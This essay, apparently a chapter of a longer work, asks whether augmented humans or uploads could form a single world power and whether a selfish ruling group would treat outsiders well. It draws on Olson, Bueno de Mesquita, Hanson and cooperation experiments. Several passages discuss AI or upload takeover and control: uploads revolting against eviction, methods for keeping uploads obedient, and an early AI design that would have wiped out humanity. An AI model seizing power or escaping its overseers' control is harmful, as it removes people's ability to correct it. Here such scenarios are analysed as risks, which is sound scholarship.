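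A merged group might need to stay united only until nobody else could resist it. During that time, its copies would have to agree with each other more than with outsiders. If they split a century later, there would be several powers again, but each would consist of versions of the same person.

### Problems that may need a single power

People might also create a singleton on purpose, because some problems are hard to solve without one. Bostrom's examples include arms races, which are costly even when nobody fights, and extreme inequality. If one state or small group is likely to gain an overwhelming lead, a world authority created before anyone knows who will win might share the benefits more fairly than the winner would.

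The problem furthest from ordinary politics comes from Hanson's 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which considers colonists spreading between stars that the first to arrive can claim. Colonists gain by using more of their resources on speed. Suppose each star offers 100 units of resources. Slow colonists use 10 on their next voyage and keep 90, while fast ones use 95 and keep 5. Everyone would be better off if all went slowly, but slow colonists keep arriving at stars that somebody else has taken, so after many generations the frontier belongs to those who use nearly everything they have on speed.

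Very high speeds make the waste worse. Accelerating a ship to 99% of the speed of light takes about 4.7 times as much energy as accelerating it to 90%, yet on a journey of 1,000 light-years the faster ship arrives only about a century sooner. If everyone agreed how to divide the stars before anyone left, there would be no reason to race. The agreement would be hard to enforce across such distances, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton might delay colonisation until it could build colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws.

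Bostrom's 2004 paper deals mainly with evolution. He argues that competition may have produced us by luck, which weakens the common assumption that it will keep producing better forms of life. On any planet where evolution failed to produce intelligent observers, nobody would be there to notice, so our own existence is weak evidence of how often evolution succeeds in producing them.

He illustrates the danger with a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". People upload their minds, copy themselves and learn to connect parts of one mind to parts of another. An upload that needs arithmetic can hire a specialised module for it, and later it can hire modules for language and for planning its life. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually replace them. Eventually, the economy may be very rich and technologically advanced but consist only of specialised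 modules, with no conscious being to enjoy the wealth.

In a second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive labour. Humour, friendship and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom doubts that they would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would prove its abilities more efficiently.

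Bostrom thinks present prosperity is weak evidence against such outcomes, because it depends on people having far fewer children than they could. An upload population might double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast, so without limits on copying, average income would fall until further copies could barely earn enough to cover their own costs.

Bostrom argues that a government that taxed outsourcing and subsidised minds that still enjoy their lives would fall behind its rivals. Suppose two blocs start with equal output, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8% because of its taxes. The slower bloc's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to 14% after 100 years, and to about 1% after 250. He concludes that only a singleton could adopt the policy without losing ground to a competitor.

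Bostrom's argument is careful but has large gaps, most of which he points out himself. He does not claim that either scenario is likely. He accepts that secure property could let the slower minds survive with a shrinking share, though he thinks the lost opportunity would still be a disaster. He also warns that a singleton created to prevent these outcomes might become a permanent oppressive regime.

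His claim that only a singleton could manage evolution depends partly on his definition, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Looser agreements have solved some global problems. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, independent states phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes were available, and no country expected to become dominant by cheating. Agreements on weapons have been more fragile. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for over a decade, until Japan announced that it was leaving. An agreement to control the copying of minds looks more like the naval treaty, because a cheater could quickly gain a large advantage.

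### What division protects

Divided power makes it easier to correct mistakes. A badly run state may lose people and ground to its rivals. Bostrom notes that it may also receive better technology from them, and that their success shows its reformers what is possible. About 3 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving, and those who stayed could compare their lives with their relatives' lives in the West.

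Rivalry between states also gives unpopular ideas a second chance. The king of Portugal turned Columbus down, but the Spanish monarchs later paid for his voyage. When China's rulers ended their great ocean expeditions in the 1430s, no other Chinese court could resume them.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes further dangers of concentrating power. If a single body is in control, an accident or successful attack there affects everyone. Leading that body would also bring more power than any other political position, which attracts ruthless people and rewards them for fighting their way to the top. Fewer independent groups would be looking for its errors. The essay is about AI, but the same reasons apply to a ruling group of augmented people, perhaps more so if the members all received the same treatment and share its unnoticed side effects.

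The essay also notes that division has risks, including many actors with weapons that could threaten civilisation. If ten powers each have an independent 1% chance per century of releasing an engineered plague, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. Emigration and good examples abroad do not help against a plague that crosses every border. Division therefore protects well against mistakes that harm only the society making them, such as a foolish tax system, but poorly against those whose damage spreads. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could get some of the benefits of both unity and division by preserving different societies within it, though they would last only as long as it allowed them to.

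### From bands to a world order?

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton is the historical trend towards larger political units. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one world order. The trend was strong early on. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had around 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today.

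Over the last century, though, the world has divided into more states. The Ottoman, Austro-Hungarian, British, French and Portuguese empires broke up, and the Soviet Union became 15 countries in 1991. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now. The British Empire once held about a quarter of the world's land and people, while no country today has as much as a fifth of either.

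Bostrom could answer that cooperation has moved up a level, from states to international institutions, and that both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. International institutions do far more than they did in 1900. But this step differs from the earlier ones. A kingdom could overrule the chiefs it absorbed, whereas any one of five countries can veto a binding decision of the UN Security Council, and Britain left the European Union after a vote. These bodies show that independent powers can cooperate, which we would also expect if a singleton never formed.

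The last step would also lack one of the main pressures behind the earlier ones. Bands and city-states often merged because they feared a neighbour or because one conquered them. A world order would have no neighbours, so it would need another cause, such as a catastrophe that frightened everyone or a conqueror strong enough to take the rest of the world.

Technology could still change the direction. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries as a balance between the advantages of scale and the difficulty of governing people who want different things. Open trade and relative peace have reduced the advantages of size, which helps explain why small countries now do well. Bostrom expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder. Uploading would change the balance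 more directly, because a ruler who could fill a continent with copies of one obedient person would no longer have to govern people who wanted different things.

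## Could a group acting in its own interest still serve the common good?

Suppose one group of augmented people does end up in charge. It might look after everyone else out of kindness, which depends on its members' characters. But outsiders could also do well under a selfish group if treating them well was profitable or cost very little. Economists and futurists have offered four reasons to expect this:

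- Sellers who compete for willing buyers have to offer them something worth having.
- A ruler who takes a large share of a country's output gains when the country prospers.
- Powerful people who rely on property law among themselves may find it dangerous to break that law for anyone.
- A very rich group could support everyone else with a tiny part of its wealth.

Past rulers needed ordinary people to grow food, work in factories and serve in armies. A group with robots or uploads might not need them for any of this.

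### What the invisible hand requires

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a merchant who invests at home because he thinks his money is safer there. He adds to his country's output without meaning to, as if led by an "invisible hand". Economists now use the phrase for any market in which people serve others by pursuing their own gain.

Suppose a clinic can treat a patient for $1,000, and five people would pay at most $10,000, $8,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $2,000. If rival clinics force the price down to cost, all five buy, and together they gain $25,000 more than they pay. A clinic without rivals earns the most by charging $6,000. Only three people then buy, and their combined gain falls to $6,000. If the clinic can also force people to pay, it can take their savings without treating anyone.

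Buyers need both competition among sellers and the right to refuse a deal to protect them from sellers' self-interest. Adam Smith knew that merchants dislike competition, and he complained that they rarely meet without plotting to raise prices. A group that can overrule everyone else faces neither competition nor refusal, so the invisible hand does not protect outsiders from it.

Smith had used the phrase "invisible hand" earlier, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), to describe a case that doesn't depend on competition. A rich landlord can eat little more than a peasant, so he gives the rest of his harvest to the people who cook for him, build his palace and make his trinkets. Smith thought this divided the necessities of life almost as evenly as if everyone had owned an equal piece of land. But the landlord shares his grain because he wants servants. If machines did the cooking and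 building, he could use his fields to power them instead of feeding people.

### The ruler's share

The economist Mancur Olson asked how a selfish ruler would behave without competitors. His *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed the bandits who raided it. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because another thief would take whatever he left. A "stationary bandit" keeps other thieves out and takes from the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them a reason to plant, build and save.

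Suppose a country produces 100 units without taxes, and output falls to 100(1 − t) at tax rate t. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is 50%. The country then produces 50 units, of which he takes 25 and his subjects keep 25. If he raised the rate to 60%, output would fall to 40 and he would collect only 24.

The ruler also gains from roads, courts and flood defences. Someone who takes a share s of all output will pay for such projects as long as each extra unit of spending adds at least 1/s units of output. A ruler who takes half of all output therefore needs each unit to add at least 2, while one who takes 1% would need it to add 100. Olson calls a large stake an encompassing interest. He contrasts it with a typical American lobby, whose members earn less than 1% of the country's income. Such a lobby gains by seeking favours until they cost society about 100 times what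 its members receive. On this reasoning, one group with a large stake might govern better than many small groups that each take what they can.

A ruling group that also earns money in the market has a further reason to keep taxes low, because high taxes reduce its own earnings. In the same example, suppose everyone pays the same tax rate and the group earns a fixed share m of market income. The tax rate that benefits the group most is (1 − 2m) ÷ (2 − 2m), which falls to zero when m reaches one half.

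| Group's share of market income | Tax rate it chooses | Total output | Group receives | Outsiders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Nine tenths | 0% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire proved more generally in 1996 that a majority earning a large enough share of market income takes nothing from others and pays for public goods at the ideal level. An augmented group might well earn that much. But the result holds only if the group pays the same tax rate as everyone else. If it could tax only outsiders, it would go back to charging them 50%, however much it earned itself. Another problem is that outsiders in the bottom row pay no tax but earn very little.

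The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last ten years would get 50 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it. Taxing it would bring him more only if he expected to rule for more than twenty years. Olson thought this gave subjects a sincere reason to say "long live the king". Augmented people who hardly aged and whom nobody could overthrow would expect to rule longer than any king, so his theory predicts that they would have little reason to seize property they could keep taxing.

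That prediction assumes the group wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson's stationary bandit resembles a business owner maximising profit, but Stalin and Mao did not behave like one. Mao had as encompassing an interest in China as any ruler could, yet his Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people and reduced the output he could tax. Olson recognised that rulers want armies, prestige and territory as well as luxuries, and that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large part of Soviet output. But a ruler who wants these things badly enough may pursue them even when doing so makes his country poorer.

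### When subjects are not needed

Even a ruler who does maximise revenue has no use for people who produce less than they cost. Olson noted that bands of hunters had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. In the tax example, subjects yield 25 units to the ruler. If machines using the same land and energy would yield 40, he would gain 15 by replacing the people.

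Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. Horses are a more worrying comparison. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, and owners fed them well enough to pull ploughs and wagons. By 1960, only about 3 million were left. Owners needed far fewer after tractors and lorries took over that work, even though most did not hate horses.

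Oil-rich autocracies show what human rulers do when much of their money doesn't come from their subjects' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that, since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil had been less likely than others to become democracies. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over a much longer period, found no sign in their 2011 study that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals made countries more authoritarian. So oil money doesn't always produce dictatorship, but it may help an existing dictator survive.

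In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) argue that leaders with large winning coalitions concentrate on effective public policy, while those with small ones mostly buy loyalty with private rewards. A winning coalition is the group of people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. It includes a large part of the electorate in a democracy, but may be a few generals in a military dictatorship.

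A ruler with $1 million could either build a water system worth $50 to each inhabitant or divide the money among his coalition.

| Size of coalition | Cash for each supporter | Value of the water system to each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $50 |
| 20,000 | $50 | $50 |
| 500,000 | $2 | $50 |

He builds the water system only if his coalition has more than 20,000 members. Critics have faulted some of the statistical tests of this theory. Its authors accepted one criticism but maintained that coalition size still predicts how much leaders spend on public goods. If two hundred augmented people needed only one another's support, the theory predicts that they would mostly reward one another. Outsiders would benefit only from things the two hundred also wanted for themselves, such as clean air or protection from epidemics.

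People outside the coalition can still threaten to revolt. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that a leader can respond by buying off potential rebels with better public services, or by restricting the freedoms that help them organise, such as a free press and the right to assemble. In related work, they found that governments that need little labour to raise revenue, such as those with oil or foreign aid, tended to restrict these freedoms. Saudi Arabia used both responses in early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world. The king announced about $130 billion in new spending, and the interior ministry banned protests. A group that no revolt could threaten would have no political reason to buy people off.

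Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies pay for schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy people produce more. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did their work instead, the powerful would lose much of their reason to invest in people. The same would follow if an augmented group used uploads to do that work.

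*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any group planning it. A company replaces its workers because machines cost less. The government comes to depend on taxes from machine owners, so it listens more to them and less to voters. People who no longer earn much can buy less of what they want and have less power to resist the next change. If several augmented groups were competing, each might go along with this to avoid falling behind.

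Both works rely mainly on historical comparisons, and some comparisons support the opposite conclusion. Norway found its main oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had elections, independent courts and a competent civil service. Many countries also support millions of retired and disabled people who will never work again. They keep their pensions partly because they vote and because their relatives and neighbours would object if the pensions ended. So people can do well without being economically useful, but in these cases they can vote out their governments.

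### Would the powerful protect outsiders' property?

Hanson thinks a shared legal system could protect people who have nothing useful to sell. He compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person needs the locals to respect her savings, even if they don't share her values or want her labour. They are likely to if they rely on the same laws to keep peace among themselves.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why working people do not seize the property of retired people. They could if they all agreed, but agreeing would be difficult, and one successful seizure would make the next easier, so everyone would have to worry about becoming the next victims. Retired people would also hear about the plan early, and their friends and families would object. Hanson sees no more reason for future robots to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate the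 old, provided the robots gain power gradually and remain part of the same society.

Suppose ten groups of equal strength each own 10 units of property, and nine of them consider robbing the tenth. Each robber would gain about 1.1 units. If each thought the robbery would raise its own chance of being robbed later by 15 percentage points, it would expect to lose 1.5 units and would leave the tenth group alone. But if the tenth group was so different from the others that robbing it raised their own risk by only 2 points, each would expect to lose just 0.2 units, and the robbery would be in their interest.

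Augmented people might well be able to rob unaugmented people without fearing the same treatment. Most working people expect to grow old, so they have a personal interest in how society treats the old, but no augmented person expects to become unaugmented. American courts generally protected settlers' property from other settlers while the government took land from Native Americans, and settlers had little reason to fear that the government would do the same to them. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million under a policy that divided reservations into private plots and sold much of the remainder.

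Hanson recognises that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wants uploads to live, work, borrow and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. *Chalmers Reply #2* repeats his advice to make the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable, and to use similar institutions within and between the two groups. This could work well for people born through embryo selection, who would have unaugmented parents and cousins. Uploads would be harder to integrate, since an upload's closest relatives might be a million copies of itself. His argument also works only if there are several powerful parties who fear one another. A cabal that kept peace among its members by giving orders could take outsiders' land without weakening any law its members relied on.

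Carl Shulman raised a different problem in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a guest post in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In Hanson's scenario, companies copy the most productive uploads until wages barely cover the rent on their computers, while ordinary humans live on investments. Shulman imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice in one company's data centre. When a new programming language replaces the one she knows, an investor pays to train one copy of another upload, Bob, and then copies him millions of times. The Alices can no longer pay their rent, and eviction means the company stops running them.

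Shulman doubts that the Alices would accept this. They might use politics or violence to get the capital they need, and other uploads who expected the same fate would have reason to help. Uploads would be more numerous and often more capable than the humans who owned the computers, and they might make up the army. He concludes that the owners would lose their property unless they had the same reliable control over uploads that he thought could create a singleton.

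Hanson answered that many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He listed several ways to prevent revolts without enslaving uploads:

- Owners could build devices into uploads' bodies that locate and disable them if they stop paying.
- They could train copies of one mind for several kinds of work, so that the copies do not all become obsolete together.
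- They could choose uploads that have never rebelled, even in simulated revolts.
- They could promise uploads a cheap retirement, perhaps running slowly in a virtual world.

Shulman agreed that such methods might work, which was his point. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use them to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number, but replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check whether applicants have a peaceful record, and that neither seemed remotely enough to create a totalitarian world government.

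Hanson is right that collecting rent takes less obedience than conquering the world. But testing minds in simulated revolts goes well beyond an employer's background check, and a dictator could choose soldiers the same way. Human investors can also take little comfort from his historical examples, which show poor people submitting to those who had force on their side. The investors would have to rely on someone else to carry out the evictions. Shulman cited the book in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed their theory of coalitions when he said he had a detailed model of how a singleton might form. Under that theory, a ruler protects the people whose support he needs, so shareholders who only collect dividends would be easy to drop.

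### Generosity when it costs little

A rich group might support outsiders even if it did not need their work and could safely ignore their property rights. If its economy were 1,000 times the size of today's world economy, 1% of its output would be ten times current world output, or roughly $140,000 a year for every person now alive. Rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in development aid in 2024. Even at that rate, the group would give away more than three times current world output each year.

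Rich people may fail to help even when they want to, because each of them decides alone. IssaRice, in *Moral public goods example*, works out how much tax the rich would accept in a case from AI researcher Paul Christiano. A kingdom has a million peasants and 1,000 nobles, and each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Each noble cares about all the peasants together as much as about himself. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps the coin.

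The nobles would nevertheless vote for a tax, because each would lose only one coin for every 1,000 the peasants received. Each noble's favourite tax rate is 45%, and he would prefer any rate below 90% to no tax. A singleton could therefore be more generous than the same people giving separately, because it could make one decision for all of them.

In the example, nobles will support at least a small tax if they care about all the peasants together at least a tenth as much as they care about themselves. A richer group would not need to care this much. If the nobles were 1,000 times richer, a ten-thousandth as much would be enough.

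But a group's wealth won't help everyone else if the group does not care about them at all. Yudkowsky discusses a similar argument about AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The argument is that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that had spread through the solar system could leave us our share while giving up almost none of the light. Yudkowsky replied that someone with $170 billion does not give you $77 just because you ask, although that is the same fraction of his wealth. This objection is strong for a machine with no interest in people. It is weaker for augmented humans, who would probably start out with some affection for their families and friends, although enhancement might change that.

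Generosity would also require a large sacrifice at first. When a group produces 1% of world output, leaving outsiders everything they have means giving up the other 99%. Once the economy has grown a thousandfold, the same amount is only about 0.1% of the total. A group in a hurry might therefore take land and energy while they were scarce, intending to be generous later, but many of the people it displaced might die before then.

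A comfortable income does not guarantee freedom either. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and education and does not tax their wages, but they cannot vote its ruler out. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who built much of the country and receive far less. A generous group would still decide whom to include and could stop paying whenever it liked.

### What the record of autocrats can show

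Studies of economic growth offer some evidence on how countries perform when their rulers face few limits. Simple comparisons of leaders are misleading, because a recession may cause a change of leader as well as follow one. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since such deaths do not usually depend on the economy. They compared growth in the years before and after each of the 57 deaths since the Second World War for which they had usable data.

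Growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, especially those without political parties or legislatures to restrain the leader, and the economists found no clear effect in democracies. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Growth therefore depends more on who the leader is in an autocracy than in a democracy, but this does not mean that autocrats are worse on average. South Korea grew very quickly under military rulers in the 1960s and 1970s, while North Korea eventually fell far behind under the Kim family.

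*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues, estimated democracy's average effect on income using data from 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democracies after an economic slump, which can make democracy look like the cause of the slump or of the recovery. The economists therefore compared countries that had become democracies with countries that had not but had similar recent changes in income. Democracy raised income per person by about 20% after 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

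They got similar results when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would democratise. That method assumes that a neighbour's new democracy does not affect a country's growth in other ways, such as by opening the neighbour's markets. The benefit seemed to come from more investment and better schooling and health.

Every autocrat in these studies needed workers and soldiers and could have lost power. If democracies grow faster mainly because they educate people and keep them healthy, an economy run by machines might grow just as fast without democracy. Its growth would also be a poor measure of how ordinary people were living. The finding about individual leaders is more likely to apply to an augmented group, because it concerns unrestrained leaders and the group would be at least as unrestrained.

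Olson's theory predicts that a ruler who feels secure will take better care of the country. In a later extension of coalition theory, however, researchers found that new leaders tend to work harder for the public, while long-serving ones drift towards corruption. This effect was small compared with the differences between political systems.

So far, death has limited how long a bad autocrat can rule. Suppose a country would grow by 3% a year under an average leader and by 1.5% under a leader one standard deviation worse. After 20 years under the worse leader, it would be about a quarter poorer than under the average one, and a successor could start to repair the damage. If the worse leader stayed for a century, it would be more than three quarters poorer.

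## Would augmented people be more trustworthy?

If a ruling group needs nothing from outsiders, how it treats them depends largely on its members' character. One hope is that much cleverer people would also be better people, because they would see the consequences of their actions and make fewer excuses. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued over a version of this idea in late 1998. They were mostly discussing artificial minds, but the same question applies to augmented humans.

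Yudkowsky asked why people should not leave moral obligations to superintelligences instead of imposing their own moral guesses. He argued that if something really was right, the reasoning behind it would bind a superintelligence too. He admitted that it would be a serious problem if morality did not bind such minds, but he saw no way to find out without trying it.

Bostrom replied that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason this would become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind might be able to tell good from bad. Whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was, so he wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives. He thought it might be worth delaying a year or two to get those drives right.

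Yudkowsky feared that the makers would choose the wrong values. An AI with a rigid definition of "human", for example, might keep people alive for billions of years while forbidding them to upload their minds or even relieve their boredom. He gave fixed values in an AI about a 1% chance of leading to a paradise. He added that people would have to ban human enhancement or accept the same constraints themselves, and that making constraints last in minds that already had goals would be 100 times less likely to work, which leaves one chance in 10,000. He did not explain where the numbers came from, but values are plausibly harder to install in a person than in a new machine.

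Bostrom (1998) suggested, as a safeguard, a rule that would let humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other rules by democratic vote. He also thought that sparing people who refused to upload would use little of the universe's plentiful resources, and that human life might turn out to have great moral value.

Yudkowsky later abandoned his view. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he wrote that he had wrongly equated what is "right" with an argument that could persuade any possible mind. In 2000 he began to wonder whether people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, which led him to work out how to give an AI a morality instead of expecting it to discover one. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes a later step, when he came to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards particular outcomes. Given a different goal, the same process could steer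 it anywhere. He concluded that his early AI design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose.

Augmented humans would start with human motives, including affection and shame, so they are a more hopeful case than a machine with an arbitrary goal, but they would also start with greed and ambition. The slides *Should Humans Become Super-intelligent Machines?* call it dangerous to give people such power, because human values are selfish. They note that the highest IQ is only about twice the average, while the largest computers are about 100,000 times as powerful as the average one. IQ scores rank people rather than measure a quantity, so "twice" has no exact meaning here. Still, no selfish person has yet had a mental advantage anywhere near as large as the gap between those computers.

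### Do cleverer people cooperate more?

Good conduct can come from caring about others or from self-interest. Suppose an augmented doctor discovers that her clinic's treatment causes a stroke in one patient in a thousand. Her intelligence helped her find the pattern, and she may see at once that hiding it would be wrong. She might warn her patients because she cares about them, or because a lawsuit would cost more than withdrawing the treatment. Outsiders could not tell which motive she had until the clinic became powerful enough to ignore lawsuits.

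As a boy, Yudkowsky thought intelligence obviously had a lot to do with ethics, since nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used it to study how intelligence affects groups in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. In their version, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12.

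Defecting always pays more in a single round, but repeated play gives people a reason to cooperate. Suppose a partner either defects every time or cooperates until you defect and then defects for good. You can copy the cautious cooperator or defect from the start. Your expected total depends on how long the game lasts:

| Your strategy and your partner's | Four rounds on average | Two rounds on average |
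|---|---|---|
| You cooperate, partner cooperates | 192 | 96 |
| You defect, partner cooperates at first | 125 | 75 |
| You cooperate at first, partner always defects | 87 | 37 |
| You both always defect | 100 | 50 |

In the longer game, trusting a stranger risks 13 points to gain 67, so it is worthwhile if you think the stranger is at least 16% likely to cooperate. In the shorter game, the gain is only 21 points, so you would need to think the likelihood is at least 38%.

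Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick a test of reasoning with patterns, then brought them back on another day to play a game in separate groups of high and low scorers. The researchers did not tell the students how they had sorted them. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, and when a game ended the students changed partners. Both groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers. The full study had 792 participants, including those who played other games or whom the researchers sorted by personality.

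Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, ending a profitable partnership. High scorers punished defection at least as reliably. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one session. The high scorers seem to have been better at pursuing their long-term interest, with no sign that they were kinder.

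*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) found a similar pattern across repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities also differ in wealth and in how well their students know each other, so this is weaker evidence than the Warwick experiment, which compared students at one university.

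The results are less consistent when people meet only once. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* describes an experiment with that result. Its hypothesis was that cleverer players were more likely to understand why defecting pays in such a game. But Proto and colleagues cite a trust game in which people with higher IQs sent more money to their partners when they moved first. When they moved second, they returned more to generous partners and less to ungenerous ones.

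### Why outsiders may not benefit

The researchers also ran mixed sessions at Warwick in which high and low scorers played together. Cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings had converged by the end, so the high scorers did not seem to be exploiting the others. This is encouraging, but the students did not know each other's scores, and everyone had the same power to retaliate.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, changed the first of these conditions by telling some players roughly how their own test score compared with their partner's. Higher scorers then cooperated less with lower scorers, and lower scorers more often cooperated while their partner defected. The researchers had suggested beforehand that clever players might not trust others to understand the game. If so, people who hold outsiders' judgement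 in contempt could harm them without wishing them ill.

Other participants played a game where both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome. When the preferred outcome paid 48 and the other paid 25, higher scorers who knew the difference in ability tried to force their preferred outcome. A separate set of players played a version where the worse outcome paid only 12, and the higher scorers among them gave way more. Lambrecht and colleagues conjecture that lower scorers had more reason to resist a bad deal and that this discouraged higher scorers from pushing for it. If so, being able to refuse helped protect the weaker players.

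An augmented group might face people who could neither refuse nor retaliate. In the Warwick game, a player who could defect every round against someone who had to keep cooperating would earn 50 points a round instead of 48, while the victim's earnings would fall from 48 to 12. A purely selfish player would defect for the extra 2 points, and being better at long-term planning would not change that choice.

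Cooperation within the group could make matters worse. Trust makes it easier for companies to fix prices and for conspirators to keep secrets. The Warwick results suggest that an augmented group might stay united more easily than an ordinary one, which would help it whether it tried to govern well or to exploit everyone else.

### Does power make people worse?

People might also change once they are in charge. It is hard to tell from politics whether power changes people, because dishonest people may be keener to seek office. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by choosing leaders at random. Government Executive (2014) reports that the participants came from a Swiss university. Each leader divided real money between themselves and one or more followers. For every 5 units a leader gained by taking more, the followers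 lost 6.

The researchers defined power as having more followers and more options for dividing the money. They expected power to make people less uncomfortable about breaking social norms. For example, if taking one more unit than people consider fair earns the leader 5 but feels as bad as losing 7, the leader will stop at the fair amount. If power reduces the discomfort to 4, the leader gains by taking as much as the rules allow.

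In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over repeated decisions. Before they led, participants had helped to establish what a responsible leader should do, so those who took too much were breaking a norm they had endorsed. Corruption was highest among people who had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

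Bendahan and colleagues had expected leaders who scored high on honesty in a personality questionnaire to be protected from the effects of power. The scores predicted how leaders behaved at the start, but honesty did not stop power from corrupting them. A clinic that chose its patients by a test of honesty might therefore get a group that behaved well at first and worse later.

In related work, Mead et al. (2018) examined whether narcissism explained the link between power and corruption, and whether power increased narcissism most in people with high testosterone. Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that people with higher testosterone showed a greater sense of entitlement and more willingness to exploit others. This supports part of the earlier result, but repeating the same game with new participants would be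 a stronger test. Neither study is much help in estimating how large the effect would be in a government. Students who lead a few strangers for an afternoon have less to gain than rulers, but they also have less responsibility and no reputation to protect.

### Making people morally better

If intelligence does not make people good, perhaps doctors could improve their motives too. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this was urgent, because cleverer people would invent more ways to cause mass death and killing is much easier than saving lives. Suppose one person in a million would start a deadly epidemic if able to. If 1,000 people knew how, there would be about a 0.1% chance that any of them would do it, but if 10 million knew how, we should expect about ten to do it. Persson and Savulescu wanted research into treatments that strengthen altruism and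 a sense of justice, and thought society might make them compulsory if they proved safe.

Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, defended a more modest idea in the same year. He argued that it could be permissible for people to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives, such as an aversion to other races or an impulse towards violence. This doesn't require agreement on a complete moral theory, since people with very different moral views can still agree that racial hatred makes someone's motives worse.

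John Harris objected in 2011 that people deserve credit for acting well only if they are free to act badly. He also thought the emotions behind wrongdoing are often the ones a moral life requires. A treatment that removed anger, for instance, might leave someone unmoved by injustice. He preferred to improve people's reasoning and knowledge. Persson and Savulescu answered that someone with a very strong sense of justice is no less free than other people, even if it makes certain crimes unthinkable to her.

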